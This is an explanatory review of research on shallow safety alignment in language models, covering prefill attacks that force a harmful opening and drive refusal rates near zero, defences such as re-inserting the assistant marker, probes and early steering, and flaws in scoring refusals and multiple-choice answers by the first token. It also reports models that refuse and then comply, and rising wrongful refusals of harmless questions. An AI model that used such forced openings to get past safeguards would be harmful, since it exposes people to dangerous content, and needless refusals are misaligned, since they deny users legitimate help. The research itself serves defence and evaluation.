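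On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, 25 forced tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. With hundreds of forced tokens, the refusal rates of most open models were close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short openings better, but it refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 forced tokens and about 0 to 15% after longer openings.

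These rates aren't the reverse of Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rates. If a model drifts into vague generalities, or refuses only after 60 tokens, Zhang and colleagues count no refusal, but Qi and colleagues' judge may also find no serious harm. The keyword search is itself a test of an opening, the one that follows the forced text, so it would count a refusal phrase as a success even if the model then returned to the harmful answer.

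Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". The table gives their refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B on four sets of harmful requests after 500 forced tokens. In the last two rows, the researchers inserted a marker from the chat template, a method explained below.

| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
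| Unmodified | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Marker re-inserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the marker | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

With a forced opening of 500 tokens, five times the longest in Qi and colleagues' recipe, the recovery-trained model still refused about half the requests, while the unmodified one refused almost none. The training clearly carried over to longer openings than it had covered, though its effect clearly weakened with depth. The claim is therefore right about the direction, but "merely" understates the gain. The Claude result is weaker evidence for the claim. The paper calls Claude Sonnet 4 deeply aligned, but its test can't show whether Anthropic trained the model on examples of recovery.

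A developer could train on longer openings, and an attacker could then force even longer ones. Zhang and colleagues expect this escalation because training a model to recover conflicts with training it to be helpful. A helpful model should continue a text smoothly, while a recovering model has to break off in the middle. Further fine-tuning can weaken recovery. After 50 training steps on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 forced tokens fell from 90% to 10%. But Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 kept more of its safety than the original after harmless fine-tuning, so how long the effect lasts may depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

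### Putting the start of a turn in the middle of a response

Any-Depth Alignment, the method that gives the paper its name, leaves the model's weights alone. It uses the marker in the chat template that opens the assistant's turn. Safety training has taught the model to refuse right after this marker, so the researchers insert it again partway through the response:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response so far.
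2. It adds the assistant marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the original response continue.

On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the refusal rate after 500 forced tokens from about zero to between 79% and 94%. It had less effect on models with weaker safety training, such as a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

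The method makes use of shallow safety alignment. After the marker, the model is again at a first output position, where its training to refuse is strongest, but the context now includes several hundred tokens of harmful text as well as the request. A first-token signal at this position can therefore reflect evidence that didn't exist at the start of the response.

A faster version skips the 20 tokens and applies a probe to the hidden state at the inserted marker. The probe separated harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy in most of the models tested, and did much better than a probe at the last token the model had written. This version's near-perfect "refusal rate" in the table above is how often the probe stopped the response, not how often the model wrote a refusal.

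All the harmful training examples for the probe came from a fine-tuned GPT model, while the harmless ones came from other collections. The probe could have learned to detect differences in style between these sources, and the main test might not have revealed this because its forced answers also came from a fine-tuned GPT model. But the probe also worked on harmful text from other models. When attacks on the request led Gemma-2-9B to write harmful answers, running the probe every 25 tokens cut the attacks' average success rate on AdvBench from 76.5% to 2.0%. The probe stopped only 0.4% of responses to a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

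The researchers had no access to Claude Sonnet 4's template or hidden states, so they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant". The refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every depth. This may not have put a marker into the response, because Anthropic states in its API reference that it combines consecutive assistant messages into one turn. If it did so here, the model received an out-of-place word in the middle of its answer, and that was enough to bring the refusals back.

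An interruption can have this effect even if its content has nothing to do with safety. Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the response with an average taken from harmful requests, and the refusal rate returned to 100%. An average from harmless requests gave the same result. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe gets a weaker signal from a line break than from the assistant marker, but that finding doesn't show how often the model refuses after each token.

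### Knowledge that the model doesn't act on

Zhang and colleagues describe the model's assessment of harm as "locked" while it writes a harmful answer. Their results partly support this description, because the same weights that continue the harmful text can also produce a refusal in response to it. The model therefore keeps its ability to recognize harm despite the forced opening and the harmful text.

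It is less clear whether the model has already made this assessment while it is writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, as the response grew longer, harmful and harmless responses became harder to separate at the last written token and easier to separate at the inserted marker. The model may have the information it needs throughout the response but judge the text harmful only when it reaches the marker, because it was trained to decide there whether to refuse. This would also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that a probe trained at the end of the prompt fails after a compliant opening.

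The evidence for an existing judgment is stronger at the end of the prompt. Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state there, from which the model computes its first token. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B with an AUROC of 0.996. A forced opening can't change this hidden state, because the model processes the request before the forced words. In the 97 cases where the model complied, the probe's average score for harm was 0.975, about the same as when the model refused without forcing.

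This probe, which reads a first-token signal, correctly identified the requests as harmful. Anyone who used it to predict refusals would still have been wrong 97 times out of 100, because the forced opening broke the usual connection between a harmful request and a refusal.

Some connection remained when the forced opening was weaker. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the strength of the harm signal predicted which ones it would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the signal still influences the response and that a strong opening outweighs it.

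### Brief steering early in the thinking trace

Researchers can also intervene in a reasoning model's thinking trace. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tested SafeThink on six open models that accept images and text. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts a short reminder to think safely, and lets the reasoning model write the step again.

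Averaged over the models, the attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%. The standard was strict: an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the thinking trace or the answer of any of three sampled responses. Accuracy on a test of visual and mathematical reasoning stayed at 63.5% after rounding.

To find out how long the steering has to last, the researchers allowed it only in the first few steps. In three pairings of a model with a set of attacks, the attacks' success rate dropped sharply within one to three steps, and steering for longer added little. The later reasoning mostly stayed safe without further steering. This resembles Kwon's finding that the early part of ordinary responses mattered most, but a reasoning step is much longer than a token.

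The wording of the reminder mattered, since phrases that told the model to think again without mentioning safety left the scores below the threshold. The researchers also drew up to 20 candidates for the next step without a reminder and kept the safest, but the result still fell short. With the reminder, two candidates were enough. The models could reason safely, but they were very unlikely to do so given the text they had written so far.

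The experiment shows that early steering can be enough, but not that later steering would fail, because the researchers varied when steering stopped and always started it at the first step. They also chose the reminder using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested it, so it might work less well on unfamiliar attacks. Since the correction comes from outside the model, the result isn't evidence that these models would recover on their own.

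### Which providers still allow prefilling

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" for fixing the format of an answer or skipping an introduction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, requests that prefill the final assistant turn now return an error from the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onward, while earlier models still accept them. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms the restriction for the two models in its title.

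Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't cite attacks, although its list of former uses includes getting around unneeded refusals. The only report about Google's models is second-hand. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, says that Gemini 3.5 and later return an error if the last message in a request comes from the model.

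Removing the feature stops users from forcing an opening directly, but it doesn't change how the model would continue one. The removal also prevents outside researchers from repeating Zhang and colleagues' Claude experiment on the newer models through Anthropic's API. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the text it continues, so no provider can withdraw the option.

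## Scoring a whole answer by its opening phrase

Researchers often score a whole answer by its opening phrase because it is easy to check whether a response begins with a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a first-token score alongside two scores on complete responses. They found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models and showed that removing it from the hidden states stopped most refusals. To find it, they had to test candidate directions from every layer and several token positions, and generating full responses for each candidate would have been slow.

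### From one token to the full text

For each family of models, Arditi and colleagues chose a small set $R$ of tokens with which its refusals usually begin. For most families this was only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen they added "As", as in "As an AI". They summed the probabilities of these tokens at the first position and took the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}}=\sum_{t\in R}p_t,\qquad \text{score}=\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

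A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0. A probability of 0.95 gives $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. The log-odds spread out probabilities at each end of the scale, where different values would otherwise look nearly the same.

The researchers used this score to compare the candidate directions and to filter their prompts. They dropped harmful prompts that scored below 0 and harmless prompts that scored above 0. This removed the prompts on which the first token disagreed with the label, so the filtered set was an easier test of the shortcut than the full set would have been.

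For their main results, they let the models write up to 512 tokens and scored each response in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", appears anywhere in the response. It can detect a refusal that comes late, but it would also count "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough" as a refusal. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content.

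### Four combinations of opening and outcome

Arditi and colleagues used two scores because a response without a refusal phrase may still be harmless, and a response with one may be harmful. The same is true of a test that reads only the opening:

| Opening | Nothing harmful follows | Harmful content follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase | A refusal that holds | Reversal |
| No refusal phrase | Recovery, correction, change of subject or failed attempt | Compliance |

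Arditi and colleagues give examples of both mismatches. In the bottom-left cell, one model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat. It began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. Another model wrote a tutorial for making a dangerous device from household ingredients, and Llama Guard 2 labeled the tutorial safe.

The example for the top-right cell came from a Qwen model. When the researchers asked it for help breaking into a secure laboratory, it first declined and then gave a general outline of the steps. Fine-tuning can also produce models that refuse at first and then comply.

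All three examples come from models whose refusal direction the researchers had removed. They show that these mismatches occur, but not how common they are in unmodified models.

### How often an opening-phrase test is wrong

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) provide counts from seven unmodified models. They wanted the variety of high-temperature sampling without losing refusals. Their software has the model start a response with greedy decoding and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. If the response stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a new one. Otherwise, it returns the greedy refusal.

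Across 2,650 prompts per model, a panel of three judge models labeled 8,512 greedy responses as refusals. The opening test missed 715 of them, or 8.4%. The share varied from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Two other models labeled how the missed refusals began, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements:

| How the missed refusal began | Number |
|---|---|
| Deflection, such as "I understand you're looking for" | 263 |
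| Objection to the request, such as pointing out that it is illegal | 188 |
| Explicit refusal in words not on the list, such as "No, I cannot" | 181 |
| Compliance, followed by an explicit refusal | 31 |
| Compliance, with no explicit refusal later | 29 |
| The software's trial response began differently from the one that the panel labeled | 23 |

Most of the errors therefore come from gaps in the list, and a longer list would fix some of them. The 31 recoveries, which make up only 0.36% of all refusals, are harder to fix this way because openings such as "I can help" also begin many ordinary answers.

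The same experiment limits how common reversals could have been. For every model and set of prompts, at most 1.9% of the greedy responses that weren't refusals matched a known refusal opening, and some of those may have been harmless. The software sent the rest on to ordinary sampling. But the researchers cut responses off at 128 tokens, so a model that refused for that long and then complied would have counted as refusing. They also added a new phrase to the list only if it had rarely preceded other kinds of response in a calibration set, so a less careful list would probably give more false alarms.

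Raising the temperature can make a phrase test much less accurate. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each. At a temperature of 1, the judges counted 95.6% of the responses as refusals, and 72.5% matched a known refusal opening. At a temperature of 2, the judges counted 92.5%, but only 47.3% matched. The refusal rate therefore fell by about 25 percentage points according to the phrase test, but by only about three according to the judges.

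Attacks also cause errors. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from four open models under three kinds of attack and used Llama Guard 3 to judge which were harmful. A keyword test for refusals predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.75 overall, ranging from 0.50 to 0.95 across combinations of model and attack.

### Where the explicit refusal starts

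The word that declines a request often comes several tokens into a response. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding with "I'm sorry, but I". In the refusals that Howard and colleagues examined token by token, "sorry" was the third token and the word that declined, such as "cannot", was the seventh. A first-token test on this model covers only the "I" that starts the stock phrase.

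In the 31 responses that first complied and then refused, the explicit refusal started a median of 22 tokens in. It started within 64 tokens in 30 of them, so checking the first 64 tokens would have caught nearly all of these refusals. In 29 cases, the model had not provided any of the requested content before refusing. A recurring pattern in the Gemma models was to offer help, mention safety guidelines and then refuse. The opening of such a response is more a polite introduction than the start of a harmful answer.

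The hidden state was a much better predictor than the wording. A simple probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted whether each of the seven models would refuse under greedy decoding, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. But when sampled ten times at a temperature of 2, the models gave at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model.

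### Tracking refusal and compliance through a response

Park and colleagues developed a method called Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), which follows a response as the model writes it. It uses the model's token scores, also called logits, and doesn't need hidden states. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write one list of refusal words and phrases, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and one of compliance words and phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1".
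2. At each position $t$, the software averages the ten highest scores among the tokens from each list and subtracts one average from the other: $S_t=\mu_{\text{comply}}(t)-\mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$. A positive margin means that the compliance words score higher.
3. It records the margin at the first position, the average over the response, and the first token at which the margin becomes negative.

The margin can differ a lot between attacks on the same question. When the researchers put one harmful question to Mistral-7B, the margin was negative by the fifth token in a failed attack but stayed positive until the forty-second token in a successful one.

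The table shows how well several measures predicted which of the 720 responses the judge would label harmful.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin at the first position | 0.680 |
| Average over the first three tokens | 0.723 |
| Average over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| Average over the whole response | 0.758 |
| First token with a negative margin | 0.784 |

Reading five tokens was clearly better than reading one. Averaging over the whole response gave no further improvement, perhaps because later text is mostly about the topic of the request and contains few words from either list.

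To compare attacks, Park and colleagues place each combination of model and attack on a plane. The first coordinate uses the margin at the first position, and the second uses the average over the response. Both have the same form:

$$\text{position}=\frac{M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Each $M$ is an average margin. $M_{\text{success}}$ covers the successful attacks, $M_{\text{harmful}}$ covers all the harmful requests, and $M_{\text{harmless}}$ covers harmless requests written in the same format as the attack. A position of 0 means that the successful attacks have the same average margin as all the harmful requests, and 1 means that they have the same average margin as the harmless ones. For example, under an attack that sets the request in a fictional scene, Llama-3.1-8B had an average first margin of 4.43 on harmful requests and 6.50 on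 harmless ones. The average for the successful attacks was 35% of the way from 4.43 to 6.50, so their first coordinate was 0.35.

This attack succeeded 55.0% of the time. An attack on Mistral-7B that adds optimized text to the request had nearly the same success rate (56.7%) and first coordinate (0.30), but its second coordinate was −0.17, compared with 0.84 for the Llama attack. The two attacks therefore looked alike at the first token and differed only as the models wrote their responses. Park and colleagues conclude that attacks with nearly equal success rates can fail to trigger a refusal at different stages, which may call for different defenses.

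The plane is imperfect evidence for this. The second coordinate is an average, so it doesn't show at which token the difference arose. For the Mistral attack, harmless requests had a lower average margin than harmful ones, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from Llama's. The position also shrinks as an attack succeeds more often, because $M_{\text{harmful}}$ includes the successful cases. At a success rate of 80%, only a fifth of the gap between successful and failed attacks remains. In five of the 12 combinations, the position was not reliably different from 0.

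### Stopping a response after five tokens

Park and colleagues also used the margin as a safeguard. If the margin hasn't become negative within the first five tokens, the software stops the response and returns a refusal. This cut the average success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%.

The average includes attacks in which the user leads up to the harmful request over several turns. These attacks produced 41 harmful responses across the four models, and the rule stopped none of them. In all 41, the margin must have become negative within five tokens, but the model still went on to give a harmful answer.

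The rule stopped none of the plain harmless questions that the researchers tried. A question passes only if its margin becomes negative within five tokens, so these questions also leaned briefly toward the refusal words, and such a lean can't be specific to refusals. When the researchers put harmless requests into the format of an attack, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of them. A stricter version that also checked the first margin reduced this to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

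The fixed word lists work worst on Qwen2.5-7B. None of the averages in the table above predicted the model's harmful responses with an AUROC higher than 0.58. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.72 from a single token, so those states contained relevant information that the lists didn't capture. Under two of the three attacks, the margin tended to move opposite to the direction predicted from the hidden states. Howard and colleagues' opening test also missed the most refusals on this model, which suggests that its refusals often use unexpected words.

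Park and colleagues made the lists from the responses themselves. Counting the listed words in finished responses gave an average AUROC of about 0.93 on the kind of data the lists came from but only about 0.65 on other attacks or models, so a list that closely fits one model's wording can still fail on another's.

### Tokens trained to announce the outcome

Opening phrases and word lists depend on the wording a model happened to learn. A developer can instead train the model to begin with a token that indicates whether a refusal follows. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) did this with the Llama-3 8B base model. They put a special "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every other answer. The model learned to start each response with one of these tokens.

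The probability of the refuse token is then a first-token signal. The software inserts the token whenever this probability is higher than a threshold the developer chooses. If the probability is 0.4, for example, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.3 and answers at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of those it should answer. The developer can adjust this balance without retraining the model.

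The token works partly as a forced opening. In training, the model saw it only before refusals, so inserting it makes a refusal likely. Jain and colleagues warn that the response may not match the token, and they used a judge to measure refusals instead of counting tokens.

In the format that *ShallowDefend* uses, the model announces its decision to comply or refuse a little later, on a line between its assessment of the request and its reply. In one version of the training, a simple rule rewards the model if its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply isn't empty. The rule doesn't check what the reply contains.

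Even so, the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. But wrongful refusals also rose on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The researchers tested whether the decision affects the reply by overwriting it. For 104 harmful requests, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with text of their own and let the model write only the reply. They compared trained models with untrained ones that used the same format because of an instruction:

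- After a forced decision to refuse, even the untrained models gave only safe replies.
- After a forced decision to comply, the untrained models gave far fewer safe replies, but the trained ones remained much safer.

The decision therefore influences the reply but doesn't fully determine it in the trained models. When the researchers forced a trained model to announce that it would comply, it often gave a safe reply anyway.

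Scoring an answer by its opening phrase can also lead to the more dangerous error of counting a harmful answer as a refusal. The researchers forced a decision to refuse, then forced the first tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of these tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well and longer ones less well, while training helped the Qwen model only slightly. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary refusals, but here it appears after the decision to refuse.

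The announced decision matched the outcome much better without forced text. The researchers drew 1,248 responses to harmful requests from the untrained Llama model at various sampling settings. About two-thirds of the few responses that announced compliance were harmful, compared with almost none of those that announced a refusal. The trained models hardly ever announced compliance with these requests.

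### Partial answers and safe alternatives

Many responses are neither a plain refusal nor full compliance, but a signal with two values has to put each one in one group or the other. Jain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model produces the refuse token and then explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it produces the respond token and an invented date. The refuse token here means that the model doesn't accept the question as asked, and an observer who took it as a sign of an unhelpful answer would be wrong.

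Judges that read the whole response sometimes mislabel such cases too. Jain and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's labels by hand and found 13 errors. In 12 of them, the model had given a qualified answer, which the judge labeled a response although the scoring rules counted it as a refusal. An apparent mismatch between the first token and the outcome may therefore be the judge's error.

Park and colleagues had two people label 240 responses to harmful requests as safe, harmful or in between. After settling their disagreements, the two labeled 108 as in between. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases, so the share would be lower in an ordinary sample. But even on the 132 clear cases, the best of three judge models matched the human labels only 78% of the time.

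*ShallowDefend* has a version with a third decision, "safe-redirect", for replies that steer a harmful request toward something harmless. The simple rule needs one correct answer, but refusing and redirecting are both acceptable responses to a harmful request, so the researchers used a judge to reward the replies instead. When they sampled repeatedly from the Qwen models with three options, 20% to 30% of the decisions differed from the one from greedy decoding. All of these changes were between refusing and redirecting, and none of the attacks succeeded. The decision was a reliable sign that the reply would be safe, but a poor predictor of whether the model would refuse or redirect.

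Partly harmful answers are a more serious problem for a trained signal. None of these formats has a label for a reply that withholds the most dangerous details requested but provides the rest. The model has to begin such a reply with the label for compliance, refusal or redirection, none of which indicates how much harmful information follows.

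## Multiple-choice tests scored on the first token

In a multiple-choice test, the tester knows every acceptable answer in advance, so scoring doesn't require a judge or a list of refusal phrases. The model receives a question, options labelled A to D and usually the word "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities of the four letters at the first output position and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. Researchers use this method to score MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still calls it "the standard protocol".

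### How a letter can win without being the answer

With $x$ for the prompt, the recorded answer is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(a\mid x)$$

The comparison covers only the four letters, whatever else the model might write. Suppose a tester asks which planet is the largest, and option A is Jupiter and option C is Saturn. These are invented probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
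|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | |
| "The" | 0.25 | |
| "Based" | 0.08 | |
| "C" | 0.03 | 50% |
| "A" | 0.02 | 33% |
| "B" | 0.006 | 10% |
| "D" | 0.004 | 7% |
| All others | 0.01 | |

When the model writes its own response, it writes "Sure! The largest planet is A. Jupiter." The tester records C and marks the model wrong. The 0.03 is the probability that a response opens with a bare C. Those rare responses need not give the same answer as the far more common ones that open with "Sure".

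The most probable first token can be an option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token, "A", matches a valid option, but here it is an article.

The method made more sense for older base models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their text often couldn't be matched to an option. Ranking the letters was a reasonable substitute. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test scored by ranking the answers by probability, points out that the method still has practical advantages: it avoids errors in extracting an answer from conversational text and gives the same result on every run.

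### "My Answer is C"

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the recorded letter differs from the written answer. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 chat model and three chat models from Mistral. The questions came from MMLU and OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions from which they kept 414 about public issues. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

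To read the written answers, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled responses. It was 99% accurate on held-out opinion responses, while a simple search for an option letter was 55% accurate. Scoring the text therefore introduces its own errors, which were small here only because the researchers trained a classifier.

On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The mismatch rate fell as the models got larger, to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models.

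Refusals caused an important part of the mismatch. Llama-2-7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions in its text, either by choosing an option labelled "Refused" or by declining in its own words. A response that starts "I don't have personal opinions" gives no letter, but the first-token method still picks one, so it may record an opinion the model never expressed. Santurkar and colleagues, who created OpinionQA, had reported few refusals, but they had left the "Refused" option out of their scoring. A considerable share of the mismatch did not involve refusals, so a test with only harmless questions would still show a mismatch.

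Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't remove it. Showing them an example of the format was often worse. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B, compared with 32.1% when the model was told to start with a letter. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the content of the answers can't explain the high share of C. The written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both kinds of answer shifted toward A and B.

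### A large mismatch behind a small gap in accuracy

MMLU questions have correct answers, so Wang and colleagues could also compare accuracy:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
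| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama-2-7B, the two methods produced different answers to more than half the questions, but their accuracy figures were only 6.1 percentage points apart. Many disagreements don't affect this gap, either because both answers are wrong or because questions marked correct under only one method are offset by questions marked correct under only the other.

In one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, Llama-2-7B refused every question in its text and so failed completely, but its letter probabilities gave it a much better score. The right score depends on the purpose of the test. The text score shows what a user would get, and the letter score may show that the model can tell the options apart.

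### Which answer is more stable

If a model knows an answer, reordering the options shouldn't change the answer it gives. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, used this idea to compare the two methods on MMLU. The researchers shuffled the options, introduced typing errors and swapped words, then used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is 0 bits if the answer is always the same and 1 bit if the answers are split evenly between two options.

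| Model | Mismatch | First-token entropy, options shuffled | Text entropy, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers were steadier wherever the two methods often disagreed. Mistral, which usually began with a letter as instructed, showed almost no difference. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* lists resistance to option order as another advantage of probability scoring, but these results suggest the opposite, at least for scores based on a single letter.

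Part of the problem was that some models didn't begin with the answer letter. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, and Llama 2 always began with a space, so its letter was the second. Reading those tokens instead made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text answers. A statistical correction for a model's preference for certain letters also helped, but for Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, the uncorrected text answers showed less of this preference than the corrected first-token answers.

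Gemma-7B also had the largest gap in accuracy: 50.8% from text and 30.2% from first tokens, where guessing would give 25%. (The follow-up puts Llama-2-7B's text accuracy at 43.1% instead of 41.0%, with the same first-token figure.)

### Does the mismatch persist in newer models?

Large gaps still occur, but they are less common and can go in either direction. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored eight open-weight models both ways on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% from letter probabilities and 45.7% from text, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from text. The median gap was only 2.8 points, but a small gap in accuracy doesn't rule out a much larger mismatch on individual questions, as happened with Llama 2.

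A low text score can also result from how the test is run. On another set of 100 questions, Gemma-4 scored 59% from its text and 66% from its letter probabilities. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompt, generation settings and answer extraction, the text score rose to 90%. From the first two scores alone, a tester could have concluded that the letter probabilities better reflected what the model knew.

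The researchers couldn't apply probability scoring to GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the interfaces they used don't provide the necessary token probabilities. A tester has to score such models by reading the text they generate.

First-token scoring still works poorly for opinion surveys. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting ten open-weight models to predict how particular people would answer political surveys, and first-token scoring was among the weakest. For the largest models, its answers also changed most when the researchers reversed the options or replaced letters with full wording. Agreement across these versions was 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. The study compared predictions with people's real answers, so it doesn't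 show how often a model's first token disagreed with its own text.

### Repairing the score with an answer stem

One apparent remedy is to prefill the response with a stem such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter is the natural next token. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight open models and 14 sets of questions. They counted how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. On MMLU, the results for four of the models were:

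| Model | Letter comes first, no stem | Letter comes first, with stem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

With the stem, Llama almost always began with an option letter, but Phi-4 still began with something else on most questions. The stem raised every model's average accuracy, measured from the letter probabilities, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Instructing the models to answer only with an option helped less reliably. The stem's benefit seems specific to closed lists of options, since Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that a generic answer prefix did not change accuracy on open-ended factual questions.

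Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% on MMLU without a stem, even though a letter was its most probable first token on fewer than one question in ten. With the stem, it scored 68.4%. The ranking of the answer letters by probability can therefore contain a good deal of information about which answer is right, even when the letters are all very improbable.

A model's first token may not be any of the permitted answers. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note and a reading-comprehension question and asked how many of 100 people who had seen only the note would answer correctly. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and several models followed that instruction first. On Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about $3\times10^{-15}$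 at the first position. The scoring software still rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and returned a forecast.

These forecasts were no better than guessing at predicting whether a reader would be right, with an average AUROC of 0.49 across three Qwen3 models. The readers in this test were the models themselves, each working from its own note. After the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about", the permitted numbers received nearly all the probability and the AUROC rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor, with an average squared error slightly higher than that of a forecaster who always said 50%.

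Guo and colleagues recommend that testers add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before comparing them:

$$\mu(x)=\sum_{t\in O}P(t\mid x)$$

Here $O$ is the set of first tokens of the permitted answers. In the planet example, $\mu$ is 0.06, which would indicate that the model was about to write something else. They also recommend looking at the most probable token, letting the model continue, and checking that the permitted answers start with different tokens. The tester still has to compare the scores with the outcome they are supposed to predict, because a high $\mu$ doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and Llama's MMLU result suggests that they can be useful even when $\mu$ is low.

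In a safety test, a stem that makes the letter a better measure of knowledge probably also makes refusals harder to observe, because a response that already begins "The correct option is:" leaves little room for "I can't help with that". Cappelletti and colleagues took the idea of a stem from attacks that use prefilling to get around refusals. Neither study of stems measured whether stems hide refusals.

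### The same hazardous questions with and without options

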